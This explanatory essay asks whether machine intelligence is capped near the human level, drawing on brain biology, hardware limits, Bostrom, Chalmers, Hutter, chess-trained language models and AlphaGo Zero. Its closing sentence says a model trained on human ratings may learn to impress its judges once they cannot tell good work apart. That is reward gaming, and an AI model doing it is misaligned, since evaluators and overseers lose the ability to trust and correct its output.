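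Energy probably matters less. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses nearly 20% of its oxygen, according to *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*. In most mammals, the brain uses only 3% to 4% of the body's resting energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the figure for humans at 20% to 25% in adults, 44% at the age of five and 87% in newborns. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* found that the brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. An adult with twice as many neurons would therefore need about a fifth more energy at rest, or roughly an extra sandwich a day. Needing that much more food could have been fatal in a prehistoric famine, but most people today could easily get it. Hofman thinks that blood could supply and cool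 a brain ten times as large as ours.

Birth looks like a more obvious limit on brain size. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* reports that a human newborn's brain has at most 30% of its adult mass, compared with 40% to 65% in the great apes. The traditional explanation is that walking upright favors a compact pelvis, which leaves little room for a baby's head. Others think birth happens when the mother can no longer supply the fetus with enough energy. *Take it to the limit* describes the cause as unclear.

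Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, compared newborns' heads with their mothers' pelvises. Humans have the tightest fit of any living ape, but bushbabies and squirrel monkeys have tighter ones. A squirrel monkey's head at birth is larger than the opening in its mother's pelvis, and in one captive colony 16% of infants were stillborn. So a species can survive even when a tight fit makes birth dangerous. Hofman doubts that the pelvis limits adult brain size in humans, because most of the brain's growth happens after birth.

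Computers avoid these restrictions:

| | Human brain | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to about 100 meters per second | About 200,000 kilometers per second in optical fiber |
| Basic rate | Most neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second | Chips run at more than a billion cycles a second |
| Power | 15 to 20 watts | About 700 watts for one H100, hundreds of megawatts for a large data center |
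| Size | About 1.4 liters | One or more large buildings |
| Copying | Nobody can copy what a brain has learned | Anyone with the files can make an exact copy |

A signal in optical fiber travels 1,000 kilometers in 5 milliseconds, so a computer could be as wide as France and have delays no longer than a brain's. Size alone wouldn't make the machine smarter, since a warehouse full of pocket calculators could still only do arithmetic. But engineers can keep adding hardware long after a brain would have to stop growing. If better software can use that hardware, we can't infer the limits of machine intelligence from the limits that skulls and nerve fibers place on brains.

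### The first species to build a civilization

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". If a species slowly evolves greater intelligence and starts a civilization once it passes some minimum, it will build computers before its brain evolves much further, because culture changes much faster than genes. Humans went from the first farms to microchips in about 500 generations. On this argument, any species that has only recently built a civilization is likely to be just above the minimum.

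Intelligence was not the only requirement for civilization, however. People with brains about as large as ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, perhaps because they needed a milder climate or larger populations. If our lineage reached the minimum intelligence for civilization early, it could have evolved well beyond that minimum before the other conditions were met. The minimum could also be close to the maximum that any brain can reach. Bostrom's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks our success proves that human intelligence is at the limit, but it doesn't establish where the limit is.

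### Chalmers's extendible methods

David Chalmers, also a philosopher, turned I. J. Good's prediction into a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Human-level AI leads to AI more intelligent than any person, and this leads to AI at least as far above us as we are above mice. The step past the human level depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems:

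1. If people build human-level AI, they will use an extendible method.
2. If they use an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending the method will produce AI above the human level.
4. Therefore, if people build human-level AI, AI above the human level will soon follow, unless something like a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it.

The second and third premises follow from the definition, so the argument depends on the first. Some methods clearly don't satisfy it. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain simulation doesn't satisfy it either, because once a simulation is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to leave room for improvement, as they nearly always have.

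Since 2010, developers have repeatedly extended machine learning with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. This supports Chalmers, but a method is extendible in his sense only if it keeps working past the human level. A method that learned purely by imitating people might improve for years and then stall once it matched them. The first premise therefore depends on whether AI can learn more than its human sources know.

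Chalmers's argument that slightly superhuman AI would lead to AI far above us also assumes that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If the gains instead shrank, with 10% in the first generation, 5% in the next, 2.5% in the one after and so on, no generation would ever be more than about 21% above the starting point. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. Estimates of how strongly AI speeds up AI research vary too widely to rule out diminishing returns. But even a 21% gain in intelligence could matter a great deal in a machine that also thought much faster than people.

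Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. It requires only that one ability, such as programming, helps systems build successors with more of that ability, and that other abilities people care about improve along with it. This avoids Kevin Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions, but only for abilities that rise together. Rapid growth in programming skill, for example, might do little to improve a system's ability to make peace.

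### How far away the physical limits are

Physics imposes a ceiling on computation. An H100 chip uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, roughly 240 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. A single operation handles many bits. If it has to erase a thousand of them, chips could still become about 240,000 times as efficient, which would take 37 years at the recent rate of 40% a year. Engineers may well stop making progress long before that. But the minimum applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased less could in principle use even less energy.

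The ultimate limit is much further off. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated from quantum mechanics that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, which is 10^35 times as many as an H100. Nobody could build such a computer, because it would have to run at hundreds of millions of degrees.

The human brain runs on 15 to 20 watts, so we know that matter can do everything a person does on that much power. In an essay published by Edge, Bostrom argues that machines could in principle process information at least as efficiently as nervous systems do. If they only matched the brain's efficiency, a 100-megawatt data center would have enough power for the equivalent of 5 million brains. Physics therefore allows much more intelligence than one person has, even if nothing can ever be more efficient than a brain.

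### Whether digital machines lack something

The computer scientist Edward Lee raised a different doubt in 2017, that a brain may be able to do things no digital computer can. All the machines we now call intelligent are digital and work in separate steps on whole numbers of bits, but nature has no such restriction. Lee accepts that machines already outdo people at remembering and finding information, and thinks nobody can settle whether human thought depends on more than computation.

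Lee adds that evolution produces more sophisticated designs than any planner could, but expects machines' disadvantage to be temporary because software evolves much as living things do. Programmers copy and modify one another's work, and users abandon what doesn't help them.

Chalmers had already replied to objections of this kind by arguing that an artificial mind need not be digital, or even a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, believes that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but if the brain is a physical mechanism, engineers could build other mechanisms that use the same processes. This reply works for the claim that some machine could surpass us, but not for forecasts about chips, which are digital.

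A better defense of those forecasts is that the brain's signals are noisy. A continuous signal can take infinitely many values, but if noise lets a neuron distinguish only 100 levels, a digital copy needs only seven bits to record everything the neuron could use. The brain might still exploit continuous quantities in a way that noise doesn't spoil, but there is no good evidence that it does. In 2026 digital machines proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, although Penrose had argued that mathematical insight goes beyond computation.

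### A top score, and speed without extra intelligence

Marcus Hutter helped devise the universal measure of intelligence, on which no agent can score above 1. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether such a maximum would make an intelligence explosion impossible. It would in a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, because many people already play the game perfectly. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every possible line of play to the end, but there are too many lines for any practical computer to do this. Chess players can therefore keep getting better without ever reaching the maximum.

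Whether this approach to the maximum looks like an explosion depends on the scale. For a score I below 1, the formula 1 ÷ (1 − I) turns 0.9 into 10, 0.99 into 100 and 0.999 into 1,000. The new scale has no upper limit, but changing the scale doesn't change how well anyone plays. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess but points out that a tiny advantage might decide everything in a competitive world, as it does in a sprint.

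The trajectory argument depends on how close people are to the maximum possible intelligence. Hutter doubts that we are near it, but cannot rule it out. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, so he finds it plausible that the sequence continues. This is a weak argument, since evolution does not steadily progress toward greater intelligence and three examples are little evidence of what comes after the last one. A stronger reason to doubt that we are near the maximum is that researchers keep finding tasks, such as Go, in which the best people are far from the best possible performance.

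Hutter also distinguishes being smarter from being faster. If someone sped up a simulated world and all its inhabitants equally, the inhabitants would notice nothing. If only one inhabitant sped up, it would have more time to think about each observation but would wait longer for the next one. Eventually, thinking more about the same facts would stop helping. If only the surroundings sped up, the inhabitants would get more information but have less time to consider it.

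One of Hutter's examples suggests a way to tell whether machines are much smarter than us or merely faster. We could record a society of machines and play the recording in slow motion. This would let us follow what they were doing if they were merely faster, but it wouldn't help if they were much smarter, just as a dog would not understand a chess game played at one move a day.

Even if human intelligence were the best possible in quality, which is unlikely, machines could still do far more than people by thinking faster. A program no cleverer than a good mathematician but a thousand times as fast would complete the work of a 40-year career in about 15 days. People who argue for a ceiling at the human level usually mean a ceiling on quality, but a difference in speed would affect economies and armies too.

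### Where more intelligence helps little

Greater intelligence helps more with some problems than with others. In chaotic systems, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a forecast double every two days, forecasting 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy would require measurements with errors about a thousand times smaller. A better mind could get more out of the existing measurements, but it could not recover details that nobody had measured. It might do better to make plans that work in any weather.

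Other problems are hard because they have too many possible solutions. Finding the best selection from n items by trying every combination takes 2^n steps, so a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more items. Cleverer methods often avoid such a search, but sometimes they are provably impossible. In OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, AI established a limit on what AI can do, assuming that P does not equal NP. That limit concerns the worst cases and applies equally to people.

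Experiments also slow research. If a drug project takes ten years and six are spent waiting for patients' results, even instantaneous thinking would cut the total only to six. But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a mind that could pick the right ones beforehand would produce up to ten times as many successful drugs from the same number of trials, without making any trial shorter. Intelligence can partly replace experiments by choosing them better, although even a very good guess may not help much in a field where nobody understands the basic mechanisms.

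These obstacles limit what intelligence can achieve, and they are a good reason to doubt predictions that a superintelligence would cure all diseases within weeks. But none of them sets a limit exactly at the human level. The room for improvement over human performance varies by task. There is none in tic-tac-toe, probably a little in long-range weather forecasting, and a great deal in mathematics.

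### Learning more than people know

The remaining reason to expect a ceiling is specific to today's AI. Developers first train language models to predict what people wrote, and a perfect imitator of people would presumably be no better than they are. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea on chess. They trained small language models on records of games from the website Lichess, leaving out games by players above a chosen rating. The training text contained only the moves and results, not the rules.

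Two models, one trained on players rated up to 1,000 and the other on players rated up to 1,300, each reached a rating of around 1,500. A third, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass the players it learned from.

The gain came from the way the models chose their moves. A model gives each move a probability and then picks one. If it picks in proportion to those probabilities, it plays like a player chosen at random from its data, and Zhang and colleagues proved that under their assumptions it cannot beat the best player in that data. They lowered a setting called temperature, which made the models favor their most probable moves more strongly. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move, while the rest divide evenly among six different blunders. A model that picks in proportion finds the right move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common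 move finds it every time, because only 10% of players make each blunder.

The model in effect takes a vote among players, which doesn't help when they share the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger players' moves varied less, which may be why the third model gained nothing. They also warn that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

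Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe this voting and two other ways in which a model can surpass each of the people it learned from:

- **Denoising.** The model follows the most common answer, and individual mistakes cancel out.
- **Selection.** Lawyers write more about law than other people do, so on legal questions the model mostly learns from lawyers.
- **Generalization.** The model combines what different people know. If one person knows that Anna's doctor is Ben and another knows that Ben lives in Lima, the model can work out where Anna's doctor lives, although neither of them could.

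Abreu and colleagues tested the effect of voting by inventing a large set of facts and 100 simulated experts. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions about the facts correctly. Real people often share misconceptions, so a model trained on their writing would gain less.

These effects explain why a chatbot can discuss cryptography, law and Russian novels better than almost anyone who knows only one of them. But voting and selection can only recover what somebody already knew, and generalization depends on knowledge that people supplied. To go well beyond what people collectively know, a system needs another source of information.

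In Go, that information came from the rules, which determine who has won without any human judgment. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero used them. Given a position, a neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program then ran 1,600 simulations per move of how the game might continue, and usually found a better move than the network had suggested. The developers trained the network to predict the search program's choices and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

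Silver and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design on the moves of human experts. It became better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used much the same method but had also learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals had worked out over centuries, and came to prefer variations that nobody had known. In their blog post *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

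Search accounted for much of AlphaGo Zero's strength. The larger version scored 5,185 on the Elo scale with search and 3,055 without it, and a 200-point lead on that scale means winning about three games in four. Without search, the network was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Search was also far less useful without the trained network.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied nearly the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, again supplying only the rules. The method was harder to use where the possible moves are not a short list. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, had a language model write programs for the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line under a special geometry. FunSearch scored the programs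 with another program and gave the best ones back to the model as examples to improve on. In eight dimensions, it found a larger set than mathematicians had known. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 tables of numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

These systems started from a model that had learned from people, but they used search and automatic checks to go beyond what people knew. The mathematical proofs of 2026 went much further. Human data seems to determine how capable such a system is at first and how quickly it learns, but not how capable it can eventually become.

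AI's advantage over people can also extend to the instructions that AI agents work from. *Skill^∞* (2026) had AI write skills, the packages of guidance that an agent loads for a particular task. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna passed 66.5% of a benchmark's tests with these skills and 61.2% with skills that people had selected. In a different agent program, the figures were 56.9% and 53.3%. The gains are modest, and passing tests is easier to measure than doing a job well.

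A ceiling near the human level is most plausible where only people can check the work. If human judges reward a model for the essays they like best, it can learn to write better than any of them, because recognizing a good essay is easier than writing one. But once the essays are so good that the judges can't properly tell which of two is better, their ratings can no longer train the model to improve, and it may learn to impress them instead.
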